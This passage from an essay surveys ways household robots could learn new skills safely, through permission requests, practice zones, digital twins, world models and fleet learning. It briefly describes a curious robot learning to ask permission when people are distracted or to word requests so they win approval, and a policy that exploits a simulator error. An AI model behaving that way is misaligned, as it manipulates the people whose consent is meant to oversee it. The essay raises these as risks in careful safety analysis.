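An agent can learn what it needs to know about a user's preferences from relatively few questions if it chooses them well. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, a 2012 paper, tested a simulated agent that asked about its user's preferences among 1,000 combinations of state and action. The best method asked nothing about most combinations and up to eight questions about a few important ones. It found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, but needed more to prove that the policy was nearly optimal.

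A robot can take up less of the household's attention by grouping its questions. Suppose we assign a cost of €0.45 to each interruption, plus €0.05 for each item in the question. Asking about eight cupboards separately costs €4.00, while asking about all eight at once costs €0.85. But the robot has to wait until it has a list, and people may read the eighth item less carefully than the first.

Standing permissions would reduce the number of questions further. An owner could tell the robot that it may practise with saucepans but never with glasses, in the kitchen but not the bedrooms, and only between ten and four. The robot could then open the saucepan cupboard and leave the medicine cupboard shut, a distinction it couldn't learn from any change to the weight on the counting bonus. Some permissions are conditional. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who lets the robot leave interior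 doors open only while the exterior doors are shut. Their algorithm can't handle such links between features, because it assumes that the answer about one feature is unrelated to the answer about another.

Permissions also go out of date, for example when somebody moves the painkillers into the saucepan cupboard or a friend with a crawling baby stays for a week. A sensible system would let permissions expire and ask again after changes like these, though the household would then have to answer some of the questions again.

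People may also answer less carefully when the robot asks often. After approving 40 harmless requests about cupboards in a week, a person may approve the next one without listening. If *r* is the share of harmful trials that the person would refuse, a question prevents only *r* × *pD* of expected damage. In the example with €1.60 of expected damage, a question no longer justifies its €0.50 cost once *r* falls below about 31%. Habituation seems likely, since most people have clicked through a cookie notice without reading it, but Ren, Zhang, Plaut and their colleagues did not measure how quickly it would set in with a robot.

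If getting permission leads to an intrinsic reward, a curious robot may learn to ask when people are distracted, or to describe a trial in the way that wins approval most often. Designers should therefore keep the timing and wording of permission requests outside the part of the software that learns from curiosity.

### Acting first and letting people undo it

Some researchers think household robots should ask less. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) argue that telling a robot what to do is itself a burden, and they cite user studies in which people preferred robots that learned their habits by watching. Their robot, GAP, has no curiosity reward. It predicts which objects a person will need and moves them into place without being asked, for example by putting out a bowl before breakfast.

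The test used three simulated households, with a language model playing the person. When a robot's move doesn't match the person's next planned move for that object, the model receives the current activity, a history of the day, and every move the person plans for about the next two hours. It is instructed to minimise the person's effort, and can allow the robot's move, undo it, or redirect the object to where the person will need it next. In the sample prompt, the robot has put a laptop on the sofa, but the person plans to use it at the desk. The instructions favour carrying it straight to the desk. The model should undo a move only if leaving the object there would do harm, as with raw steak in a cabinet, or if the person has no foreseeable use for the object.

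GAP saved this simulated person a net 17.7% of their usual actions, although they had to correct for its mistakes in another 11.7%. STREAK, an earlier method that had done well on recorded data, made the person undo so much that their workload rose by about 160%. Testing permission gates with fixed answers could mislead researchers in the same way, because such a test can miss how people react to what the robot does.

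For small, reversible moves, acting without asking first may be the better policy. When GAP helped with a task already under way, about 38% of its moves were wrong. If putting an object back costs as much as answering a question, €0.50, then acting costs an average of €0.19 per move, compared with €0.50 for asking. The calculation fails if the robot drops a bowl, because nobody can undo that.

Patel and Chernova used a simulated user instead of real ones, and they say that studies with real users should validate it. The simulated user has no instruction to object to a move because it startled someone or because the laptop was private. A real person might also be too weary to correct a misplaced object, and the robot would count that as acceptance. Explaining a move afterwards might help, but it would not mean the person had consented.

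### Questions the robot does not think to ask

Asking permission protects the household only if the robot realises that it needs to ask. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, because its model doesn't include dirt on rugs. Zhang and colleagues' robot would not ask about the dirt either, since their method assumes that the robot knows everything its actions change. KnowNo can fail in a similar way. If the camera misses the metal bowl, only one option remains and the robot goes ahead without asking.

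Similarity can also mislead a robot. A robot with permission to practise with an ordinary mug may find the father's mug, which looks almost the same, and apply the same permission to it. Plaut and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the robot's description of the world places situations that call for different treatment far enough apart. A camera image doesn't do this if the mugs differ only in who drank from them.

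People are also poor judges of trials that they can't picture. Ren and colleagues' guarantee holds only if people answer faithfully, and Zhang and colleagues assume that people understand the feature they are asked about. "May I practise with the drawer?" sounds harmless to someone who imagines a gentle pull and hasn't been told that the robot will pull 40 times, brace itself against the cabinet, and leave the knives within a child's reach. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never stumble into that disaster alone.

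A better request would state the worst likely outcome, the number of attempts and the condition in which the robot will leave things. It could include a short simulated video. But a robot can only describe dangers that it has predicted, so the request may leave out the most important one without either side knowing. For this reason, permission should be required in addition to the caps on force and speed, and should never lift them.

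### Whose permission counts

Members of a household may also disagree about whether to allow a trial. Suppose each of four occupants independently has an 80% chance of approving. If the robot needs all four to agree, it gets permission 41% of the time. If one approval is enough and the robot may ask each person in turn until somebody agrees, it gets permission 99.8% of the time. A curious robot would have a strong incentive to keep asking, so a refusal from one person should stop it from asking the others.

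Patel and Chernova note that a robot serving several people would need some hierarchy of control or ownership, and that carers, doctors and the law may add other demands. They regard the conflict between a carer's instructions and a user's wishes as an ethical problem, which their method does not try to resolve.

It seems fairer to ask whoever would bear the harm than to give the buyer the final say. Relying on the buyer would be simple, but it would let one person consent to risks for everyone else. People would instead decide about their own belongings, such as a guitar, and the bedrooms they sleep in. In shared rooms, any occupant should be able to stop a trial. This arrangement leads to more refusals, and the robot needs information about what belongs to whom, but a refusal usually means only a lost chance to practise.

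Young children cannot meaningfully accept a risk, and a four-year-old may happily let the robot into the medicine cupboard. The robot should therefore never treat a child's permission as enough to start a trial. It should still take a child's objection into account, because a child who says "go away" is expressing the kind of distress the robot is supposed to avoid. Parents can agree to a trial on a child's behalf, but that is not a reason to approve one that frightens the child.

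Guests usually have no say in the standing permissions, and some may not know that the robot experiments. A guest may find it awkward to refuse in front of the host, and a cleaner or babysitter may worry about losing work. The safest default is to suspend self-directed practice around visitors unless they have agreed to it, and to provide a stop command that anyone can use. Agreeing to a trial does not mean agreeing to have it recorded.

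## Practising in empty homes, set zones and simulated copies

A robot would have to ask most of its questions because people and their belongings are close to the experiment. Supporters of the fourth view would instead let the robot practise while everyone is out, in a marked area with objects nobody minds losing, or in a simulated copy of the home.

Practising away from people also makes the other safeguards easier to provide. The guarantees behind enforced limits assume that the world follows fixed rules, and this is much closer to true in an empty kitchen than in one with a toddler. An empty home also prevents a robot that is drawn to people from following them around.

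### While everyone is out

The robot first has to know that the home is empty. Motion sensors, door contacts and residents' phones each give part of the answer. Suppose that somebody is asleep upstairs on 10% of weekday afternoons, and that the motion sensor misses a sleeper 80% of the time. If the sensor detects nothing,

chance of a sleeper = (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%

The quiet sensor has lowered the chance that someone is home only from 10% to 8%. Phones help the robot detect adults who carry them, but not a child, a guest or a cleaner whose phone it doesn't recognise.

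A button by the front door would work better. The last person out would press it, as they would arm a burglar alarm. This is a permission gate, but one press could cover 40 trials. If the robot asked about each trial, at €0.50 of attention per request, it would cost the household €20. The last person out can be wrong about whether anyone is still home, so the robot should also check its sensors.

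The robot should also finish practising before anyone is due back. If people return at 5.30 on average, with a standard deviation of half an hour, a robot that stops at 4.30 will still be practising when somebody walks in on about 2.3% of days, or roughly six in 250 working days. The session should therefore end whenever the front door opens, and the robot should never start anything it can't safely abandon within a few seconds.

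Practising slowly causes little inconvenience when nobody is waiting for the result. A robot that practises at a quarter of its normal speed hits things with a quarter of the force. A skill that takes 20 hours to learn at full speed would then take 80, or 20 four-hour afternoons. Slow practice doesn't suit every skill, since a brush has to move fairly fast to sweep anything.

### The dog, the sleeper and the tap

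A home without people may still have a dog in it, with nobody to call it away from the robot. A robot rewarded for prediction error could spend an afternoon provoking the dog. The owner can shut the dog in another room or let the robot practise only during walks, but it is harder to plan around a cat that comes and goes through a cat flap.

An accident can also do more damage when nobody is there to notice it. Suppose the robot accidentally turns on a tap above a blocked sink, and water runs at 10 litres a minute. Someone at home who hears it within five minutes has 50 litres to mop up, but if nobody comes home for four hours, 2,400 litres will have run, and some may have reached the neighbours downstairs. A fire would be far worse. Unattended practice should exclude water, heat, gas and anything that burns easily, and the home should have leak and smoke detectors that can stop the robot,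 although these can only limit the damage.

Practising in an empty home protects people from the robot's moving arm, but the robot may still leave hazards behind, such as an open stair gate. It therefore has to put the room back as it was and report anything it couldn't restore.

Some homes are also rarely empty. People who are too frail to go out may want a robot's help more than anyone, but their robot would have the least time alone to practise. It would need a set zone or a simulated copy of the home.

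### A corner to practise in

To set up a zone, the robot maps the home with its cameras and depth sensors, and the owner draws a boundary on the map, much as robot vacuum owners do. The software then rejects any movement that would cross the line. This rule has to cover the wheels, the arm and whatever the arm holds. If the arm reaches 0.8 metres from the centre of the base and the zone is 2 metres square, the centre must stay within a square 0.4 metres wide to keep every possible arm position inside the zone. The robot can use more of the zone if the software tracks the arm itself, but then a tracking error can put the arm over the line.

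The zone's boundary should be a constraint rather than a penalty. Once the robot has mastered everything inside the zone, anything new will be outside it, and the reward for exploring there could outweigh a penalty. The household can delay this by changing the objects in the zone from time to time.

Those objects might be plastic cups, soft toys and an old chest of drawers. Mendonca and colleagues let an arm explore toy kitchens, which were practice zones of this kind. But a robot that handles whatever is unfamiliar may spend weeks on things nobody needs, so how it chooses what to practise on matters.

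### Choosing what to rehearse

*Practice Makes Perfect* (Kumar, Silver and colleagues, 2024) divides the robot's day into task time, when it does what someone has asked, and free time, when it chooses its own actions. The robot arrives with a fixed set of skills, such as picking up, placing and sweeping. Practice changes only the settings of each skill, such as sweeping speed, and this limit is itself a useful safety measure.

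Before each trial, the robot makes three calculations for every skill. It estimates how often the skill succeeds now. It extrapolates how much one more round of practice would help. Then it situates the skill, which means working out how much that improvement would help with the tasks people actually set. For a plan with *n* steps,

chance that the plan works = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₙ

where each *c* is the success rate of one skill. Suppose the household wants toys swept into a bin, which requires the robot to pick up a brush and sweep. At present the plan works 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time.

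| Skill | Success now | Predicted after practice | Plan would then work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the brush | 90% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Sweep | 50% | 60% | 54% |
| Stack cups | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Balance a ball on a slope | 0% | 0% | 45% |

The robot practises sweeping. If it practised its worst skill, it would try to balance the ball, which it can never do. If it practised only the skill that would improve most, as a learning-progress reward encourages, it would stack cups, which nobody has asked for. In three simulated environments, Kumar and colleagues found that their method needed fewer trials than either alternative.

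What the robot practises therefore depends on what the household wants. When the simulated robot had to put away two toys, it practised sweeping about 110 times on average. When it had to put away only one, it never practised sweeping and instead practised dropping the toy into the bin.

The researchers also tested the method on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. One task was to make a ball stay on a sloping table, part of which was slippery. The robot had to discover that it should put a ring on the rougher part and set the ball inside. It failed every test before practice and passed 80% after 240 attempted actions. On the second task, sweeping toys into a bin, its success rate rose from 53% to 93% after 120 actions and stayed there. These figures are averages over five runs of one to three hours each, with three tests per run at each stage.

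That is fast enough to fit into an afternoon, but the room was unusually convenient. According to MIT EECS's *Helping robots practice skills independently to adapt to unfamiliar environments*, the tables were low enough for the robot to see what was on them, and the researchers printed a special handle for the brush. The method also assumes that the robot can always get back into position to practise, which it can't do if the ball rolls under the sofa.

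### Putting things back

In most laboratories, a person resets everything between attempts, sometimes as often as once a minute. Stanford AI Lab describes a simulated task, steering a fish to a goal, in which the learner did worse as the gap between resets grew from 1,000 steps to 100,000, because it stayed where the reward was high and explored too little elsewhere.

One remedy is to teach the robot to undo the task as well as do it. In *Self-Improving Robots*, Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm with two policies that take turns. One policy hangs a cloth on a hook, for instance, and the other takes it down. In an earlier method, Leave No Trace, the second policy learns to return everything to its starting position. In the newer system, MEDAL++, it aims for any situation that a person passed through while demonstrating the task. In some of these the task is nearly finished,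 so the robot can learn the easy last step before the harder earlier ones.

The arm practised four tasks, including covering a bowl with a cloth and inserting a peg. It started with about 50 demonstrations and practised for about 20 hours. Its success rate was 30–70% higher than that of a policy that only copied the demonstrations.

People had to reset the scene fewer than 50 times in 20 hours, which is excellent for a laboratory. But 50 resets would be one every 24 minutes, so a four-hour session in an empty home could need as many as ten, with nobody there to do them. As an example of when a reset is needed, Stanford AI Lab describes a mug that the arm has pushed out of its reach. A related method, PAINT, learns when to ask a person for help, so it also needs a person.

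A robot could also use curiosity to get back to fresh starting points, and an earlier system rewarded its second policy for reaching unfamiliar states. Sharma and colleagues argue that this doesn't scale to larger spaces, where the robot can wander into situations that are hard to recover from. Their argument is a good reason to keep a curious robot in a small zone.

Undoing a task also benefits the household by leaving the drawer shut. MEDAL++ doesn't guarantee this, because it can return to any point in the demonstration, including one where the drawer is half open. A home robot could use such halfway points during practice, but it should restore the original arrangement before the session ends.

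None of this helps with objects that the household keeps out of the zone, which may be the ones the robot most needs to learn about. Stand-ins can behave differently from these objects. A plastic cup lacks a wine glass's thin stem, and an old chest of drawers may slide smoothly while the kitchen drawer sticks. In *Reconciling Reality through Simulation* (Li, Torne and colleagues, 2024), a policy trained on four simulated drawers opened a different, real drawer in only 10% of tests, while a policy trained on a simulated copy of that drawer opened it in 90%. Training on more than four drawers would probably have narrowed the gap. Still, the result suggests that practice on stand-ins may not carry over, and it is a strong argument for copying the home itself.

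### Copying the kitchen

To make a digital twin, Li and colleagues start with photographs or a video, which ordinary scanning software turns into a three-dimensional model. In this model, the worktop, the cupboard and everything on them form a single piece. A person then uses a graphical tool to cut out the separate objects and mark the joints, so that drawers slide and doors swing. In a trial with six people, five of whom had never worked with a simulator, this took about 15 minutes of active work on average. The scan is also a detailed record of somebody's home, which raises a privacy problem.

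Training then has four steps:

1. A person demonstrates the task about 15 times on the real robot, and a first policy learns to copy them.
2. That policy tries the task in the twin. The software keeps the successful attempts, together with the exact position of every object, which a simulator knows and a real robot doesn't.
3. Reinforcement learning improves a second policy that can see those exact positions. It earns a reward for reaching the goal and an extra incentive to stay close to the successful attempts, while the software moves the objects around between tries.
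4. A third policy, which sees only what a depth camera would show, learns to imitate the second one and also trains on the real demonstrations. This is the policy that runs on the real arm.

The tasks included putting a book on a shelf and a plate in a rack. The real arm succeeded 91% of the time when the researchers had moved the objects, 77% when they had also added clutter, and 75% when they interfered during the attempt, for example by closing a drawer the arm had opened. A policy trained only to copy 15 demonstrations succeeded 25%, 11% and 5% of the time under the same three conditions.

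The twin can be less accurate if the robot gets some real-world practice afterwards. For *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) built rough simulated scenes without tasks, each in under 20 minutes. The robot received an intrinsic reward closely related to empowerment. It learned a set of behaviours that each controlled one thing, such as the position of its base or its contact with a whiteboard, while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Penalties for collisions, high forces and jerky movements made these behaviours gentler.

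The real robot then learned each task by choosing among these behaviours instead of controlling its joints directly, and its reward came from the task. So the open-ended exploring happened in the simulator, and the robot only worked on a specific job in the real room. I expect most households would prefer that arrangement.

Hu and colleagues tested this on a two-armed robot on wheels. It wiped marks off a whiteboard, with and without an obstacle, and swept rubbish from a table into a tray or a bag. Each task took 50 minutes of real practice. The table shows the total results for all four tasks.

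| Method | Successes in 40 tests | Safety violations during real practice |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours from simulation, then real practice | 33 | 5 |
| Real practice only | 0 | 45 |
| Task learned in simulation, no real practice | 8 | – |
| Task learned in simulation, then real practice | 9 | 130 |

The last row shows that simulating first is not enough to make real practice safe. The robot in that row could still move its joints freely, and it broke a safety rule about every 90 seconds. Most of the improvement in safety came from restricting the robot to gentle behaviours.

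In Robohub's *How can robots acquire skills through interactions with the physical world?* (2026), Hu describes those behaviours as "pretrained to be always safe". Five violations in 200 minutes is a very good result, but it isn't "always safe". Four of the five happened in the task with the obstacle, a bin missing from the simulated scene.

### Practice in a learned model

A robot can also practise in a world model, which learns from recordings to predict what the cameras will show after each action. Nobody has to scan the room or mark the joints. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RISE*, combined a model that generates video of the next few moments with a second model that scores how far the task has progressed. The score for a short burst of actions is

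advantage = average predicted progress − progress now

Suppose a box is 40% closed. If the model predicts progress of 42%, 46% and 50% over the next three frames, the average is 46% and the advantage is +6 points. If it predicts that the flap will slip, with progress of 38%, 30% and 25%, the average is 31% and the advantage is −9 points. The policy learns from both predictions without damaging a real box.

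After this practice, a real two-armed robot sorted bricks from a moving conveyor belt in 85% of tests, packed a backpack in 85% and closed a box in 95%. A policy trained only to copy demonstrations succeeded in 30–35%. These were laboratory tasks, but the results are encouraging for homes because cloth and cardboard are hard to simulate by hand.

The method still needs real experience. The models learned from demonstrations and from the robot's own successes and failures, and the policy also learned from human corrections. Success at sorting bricks was 50% when earlier recordings made up 60% of the training mix, but only 5% when they made up 10%. The method also needs a lot of computing. Adapting the two models to a task took about four days on eight processors, or roughly 770 processor-hours, in addition to a week of general training on 16.

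### Surprises the copy lacks

A simulated copy contains only the information about the home that its makers put in, directly or through recordings. Li and colleagues gave every object the same default mass and friction, so a robot could pull the simulated kitchen drawer a million times and become very good at it without finding out that the real one sticks. Measured by the information-gain reward, those pulls yield nothing about the real drawer, although they may yield plenty about the simulator.

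That difference matters for a curious robot because mistakes in the simulator are also new to it. When Li and colleagues trained a policy without demonstrations, it learned to open a toaster by pushing on the bottom, which worked only because the simulated joint was slightly misplaced. Demonstrations kept later policies from using such tricks by discouraging unusual behaviour, which is also what curiosity is supposed to produce.

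The gaps also tend to involve the things a household worries about. Depth cameras are unreliable on thin, transparent and shiny objects, so a wine glass may be missing from the scan. Hu told Robohub that pouring water and folding clothes are hard to simulate, and that an accurate simulator can take days or months to build for each task. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their world model can predict physically impossible events in rare situations. Because its errors build up, the model predicts at most two bursts of action from each recorded moment, so it would miss any harm that appears minutes later.

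Copies also go out of date. Training for one task took Li and colleagues about two days, and somebody may move the toaster in that time. *Real-is-Sim* (2025) may help with this by using a copy that corrects itself against real measurements 60 times a second. Its developers have so far demonstrated it on only one laboratory task, pushing an object. Such a copy would show that a toaster had moved if the cameras could see it, but not that somebody had moved painkillers from one closed cupboard to another.

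### Short real trials with someone watching

Defenders of the fourth view can accept all this and still use the simulator for the riskiest part of learning. The robot would make its clumsy early attempts there, then finish with short real trials while a person watches. Kumar and colleagues suggest that even a rough simulation could speed up real practice and let the robot check actions it might not be able to undo. A manufacturer could run some of the real trials on robots in its own laboratory, but others would have to take place in the home, where the robot can practise on things like the drawer that sticks.

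The time people must spend seems bearable for a few skills. Ten tasks with fifty minutes of supervised practice each would take a little over eight hours. By Li and colleagues' figures, making a simulated copy and demonstrating one task takes about 45 minutes. A family might need longer, because the researchers in both cases were experienced with robots, and Hu and colleagues had not yet automated resetting the scene or scoring each attempt.

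The robot can shorten the trials by using the simulator to choose them. Suppose it simulates the drawer with low, medium and high friction. A very light pull moves the drawer in none of the three versions and a hard pull yanks it out in all three, so trying either for real would reveal little, and the hard pull might break something. A moderate pull moves the drawer 12 centimetres, 4 centimetres or not at all, so the robot can try that pull on the real drawer to find out which version is closest. This is the same idea as ensemble disagreement, but the robot looks for the disagreement in simulation and needs only one moderate pull in the kitchen.

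This method works only for properties that somebody thought to vary. If every simulated drawer contains cutlery, the simulations' predictions will not differ when the real drawer contains a sleeping kitten. A person watching might know to check, so it is better to run the first real trials while somebody is at home and use the empty house to practise what has already gone well.

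## Learning from the fleet instead of exploring at home

Supporters of the fifth view would not run even supervised experiments on the kitchen drawer. They think a home robot should use a model its maker has already tested, and that experiments belong in laboratories, where broken glasses are cheap to replace and everyone present has consented.

Part of their case is that robots learning separately would repeat the same mistakes. Suppose a robot has to break 20 glasses before it can handle them reliably. If 100,000 home robots each learn this for themselves, they break two million glasses. A laboratory could instead break 2,000 glasses of a hundred different kinds and send the results to every robot. Glasses behave much the same from one kitchen to the next, so nearly all of the two million breakages would provide information the manufacturer could have supplied.

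Learning at home also makes the maker's testing out of date, because the robot soon differs from the version that was tested, and nobody checks the new version before it handles dangerous objects such as knives.

### Why trying everything ends badly

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) also give a theoretical argument against open-ended exploration in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They study asymptotically optimal learners, which, given enough time, must do as well as anyone could from the position they have reached, whatever computable rules their world follows. A learner can meet this standard despite earlier mistakes. One stuck at the bottom of a pit meets it, because a perfect agent could do no better from there.

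The proof shows that an agent with this guarantee must keep trying everything. Suppose a robot has turned the gas tap 1,000 times and gained nothing. What it has seen is still consistent with a world where the next turn brings the highest possible reward forever. If the robot never turned the tap again, it would fall short in that world, so it would not have the guarantee. The same reasoning applies to any plan that a computer program could carry out, in any situation that keeps coming up.

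Some of those plans are disastrous. If each attempt has at least a chance ε of causing the disaster, then

chance of no disaster after *n* attempts ≤ (1 − ε)*ⁿ*

The chance of avoiding the disaster shrinks toward zero as the attempts continue, as it did for the photograph album that every trial put at risk. The disaster therefore either happens or becomes something the agent can no longer cause. When the disaster is the agent's own destruction, Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, but the theorem covers any event, including a kitchen fire. A robot might become unable to start a fire because its owner has locked it in the garage.

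The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world yields almost perfect rewards forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. It also assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable world in advance. Much reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, which in a home would mean that a robot could restore a vase it had broken.

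A curiosity reward that fades does not solve the problem. Cohen and colleagues discuss two agents that explore for information gain, which runs out as they learn, but both agents still eventually try everything.

A robot that doesn't need the guarantee can stop exploring, and Cohen and colleagues show that stopping can be rational. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the time never comes. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1%, and another try would be worth at most 0.46. So the agent keeps taking the first action, even though it may be missing a higher reward.

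The theorem is a good reason not to promise that a home robot will eventually find the best way of doing everything. It is a weaker reason to ban experiments, because it describes the limit of endless time and doesn't estimate the risk in a year of practice. It also doesn't apply to a robot that explores only within enforced limits, since that robot is no longer guaranteed to find the best way of doing everything. The theorem applies to laboratories as well as homes. An agent that tried everything in a laboratory would cause every disaster possible there, but a laboratory can keep the worst ones out of the agent's reach.

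### Learning from recordings

A home robot that doesn't experiment can instead learn through offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, with no robot acting during training. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review of robot models that combine vision, language and action, describes offline learning as a lower-risk alternative to learning by live trial.

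Each step of a recording contains a state, an action, a reward and the state that followed. The software estimates how good the action was from

value of action = reward + γ × value of the next state

where γ is the discount factor. By working backwards from a success, it can give credit to a careful grip on a teapot for a cup of tea that the robot served three minutes later.

Learning from recorded data is difficult because the value of the next state depends on what the robot does there. If the software assumes the robot will take the action with the highest estimated value, it will often choose one that nobody recorded and whose value it has badly overestimated. A robot learning by live trial would discover the error by trying the action, but an offline learner can't, so most methods keep it close to the recorded actions.

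*Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this by ranking the recorded actions by estimated value. For example, if five recorded ways of holding a teapot have estimated values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the software uses the third-lowest value, 0.5, at a setting of 0.6 and the highest, 0.9, at a setting of 0.9. It ignores a sixth grip that nobody has tried, even if the network would give it a high value. When uncertainty about a situation is high, the software lowers the setting, which makes its estimate more cautious. A curiosity reward instead gives the robot extra reward for uncertainty.

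The recordings also need to include mistakes, or the robot can't learn which actions to avoid. Wang and colleagues, working with the Chinese robot maker AgiBot, had 652.5 hours of recordings. About half were successful demonstrations, and 128 hours came from earlier policies, including some failed attempts. The other 188 hours were "play", in which people explored for the robots by deliberately steering them into failures and unusual situations.

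The American company Physical Intelligence uses offline learning in repeated rounds, a method it calls RECAP. In *π∗0.6* (2025), it trains one network to estimate how well an attempt is going and labels each action good or bad by whether it helped enough, much like the progress score in *RISE*. The policy learns from both kinds of labelled action, and in use it always receives the label "good". Wang and colleagues credit RECAP with substantial gains on individual tasks but object that collecting, training and redeploying in rounds makes it slow to adapt. For a household, the gap between rounds is useful because the maker can test the new policy before sending it out.

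### Sixteen robots and one policy

Wang and colleagues wanted a faster loop, in which a fleet keeps learning while it works:

1. The policy first learns to copy the demonstrations, then improves through offline reinforcement learning on all the recordings.
2. Sixteen two-armed robots run this policy on their assigned tasks. A person can take over when an attempt is going wrong.
3. Each robot uploads every complete attempt, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
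4. A central computer trains the policy on old and new recordings in roughly equal parts.
5. After every 50 training steps, the computer sends the latest policy to all 16 robots, which load it before their next attempt.

Four robots worked on four kinds of grocery restocking. The other 12 made tea, fruit juice or cocktails, or packed shoes into a box, jobs that take three to five minutes. The online stage lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of experience. The table compares the result with other ways of training, including the researchers' own version of RECAP.

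| Training | New robot-hours | Score on long tasks | Score on all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 0 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Copying, with human corrections | 60 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, two rounds | 120 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Offline reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Offline, then online | 60 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Offline learning halved the shortfall from a perfect score, from 0.24 to 0.12, without any new trials, which is good evidence for the fifth view. But the online trials then cut the shortfall to 0.05, and the improvement was largest on the long tasks, which are closest to housework. More data can't fully explain this improvement, since RECAP had twice as many new robot-hours and scored lower, although the methods also differ in other ways.

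Human judges scored each step of the long tasks and gave half marks for a small flaw or a single retry, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean that 91% of the cocktails came out right. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

None of the 16 robots had a curiosity reward. They learned from ordinary attempts at jobs people had given them, so the online gains show that real trials help, but not that a robot needs to choose its own trials.

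### Practice compared with more demonstrations

A company that wants to avoid live trials could collect more demonstrations instead. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, compared the two approaches at Google DeepMind. They trained a model to copy demonstrations and also to predict how many steps remained before the robot reached its goal. During practice, the robot earned

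reward = predicted steps remaining before the action − predicted steps remaining after it

If a move lowers the predicted number of remaining steps from 40 to 35, the reward is 5. If the robot then drops the peg it is holding and the prediction rises to 60, the reward is −25. The model also detects when an attempt has succeeded, so one person can watch several robots practise.

A robot arm trained to push blocks around a table by copying demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time. Adding 10% more robot time as practice raised the success rate to 75%, while collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%. Through practice, robots also learned skills well outside those in the demonstrations.

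The robot calculates this reward itself, but the reward depends on a goal that somebody has set, so it isn't curiosity. It also tends to keep the robot in situations that the demonstrators handled well, which is much more comfortable for a household than having the robot seek out unfamiliar ones.

*Real‑World Reinforcement Learning* (Lei, 2025) describes a similar pattern in a system called RL-100. The system first learned by copying people, and most of its improvement then came from repeated offline learning. A small amount of live practice raised its success rate from about 95% to over 99%. The finished policies succeeded in all 900 tests across seven tasks, but the true failure rate could still be about one in 300. For a robot doing 30 jobs a day, that would mean a failure about every ten days.

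In *ENPIRE* (2026), NVIDIA and its collaborators handed much of the experimenting to AI programs that write and run code. The programs first set up each task so that the robots could reset the scene and score their own attempts. They then read research papers, proposed changes to the training, tried them on real robots and kept what worked. The tasks included inserting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. When the researchers compared teams of one, four and eight programs, larger teams could succeed sooner, but their robots were idle more of the time while the programs read one another's results.

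NVIDIA reports a 99% success rate, which it labels "pass@8" without defining the term. In software testing, pass@8 usually means that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If NVIDIA means the same and the attempts are independent, a policy that succeeds on only 44% of attempts would score 99%. That rate would be acceptable for handling pins but too low for wine glasses, which a failed attempt can break.

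These systems all improved through live trials, which supports moving experiments out of the home more than it supports abolishing them. ENPIRE suggests that a laboratory could run many of those experiments with little human labour, at least for tasks that a robot can reset by itself. Resetting is much easier when the robot has to put a pin back in its box than when it has to put flour back in its bag.

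### One robot against ninety-six

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which also used AgiBot robots, comes closest to a direct comparison between fleet learning and learning on a single robot. The five tasks were arranging flowers, folding a T-shirt, plugging in a phone's charger and then putting the phone on its box, assembling a stool, and packing a phone and its accessories. Both methods started from the same policies, which had learned from human demonstrations and corrections and succeeded 81% of the time on average.

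In the fleet method, robots repeat a task and people record only whether each attempt succeeded. When a robot fails, the software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the failure and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar-looking moments. It then trains the policy more heavily on what the successful robots did next. Like a good curiosity signal, this directs learning towards the policy's weak points, but it needs no extra experiments. When 16 robots packed phones, the success rate was 86.7% with the search and 64.2% without it.

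By contrast, the single robot's large model stayed fixed, and the robot learned small corrections to the model's movements, within a set limit. People also took over during parts of its training to show it what to do.

Fleet learning reached 97.3% on average and the single robot 85.0%. The researchers tested every policy 120 times per task, on two robots that had taken no part in the training. The results for packing a phone show how much the size of the fleet mattered:

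| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 79.2% |
| Fleet of 4 | 50.8% |
| Fleet of 8 | 70.8% |
| Fleet of 16 | 86.7% |
| Fleet of 32 | 92.5% |
| Fleet of 96 | 98.3% |
| One robot, with human corrections | 85.0% |

The averages make the comparison look more one-sided than it is. The fleet of 96 made 9,834 attempts in a day, or about 100 per robot, while the single robot made only about 40 attempts at this task. At the same rate, the fleet of 16 would have made roughly 1,600 attempts, yet it did hardly better than the single robot. Having a person step in to show a robot what to do may help it as much as a great many unsupervised attempts.

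The test also favoured the fleet, because the researchers ran the single robot's policy on other machines, where it lost the main advantage of learning on one robot, which is adapting to its own arms and surroundings. They did not test either method in a home or measure breakages. So the study is good evidence that a large fleet produces a better general policy, but it doesn't show which method would serve a particular household better after a month.

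### The drawer that sticks only here

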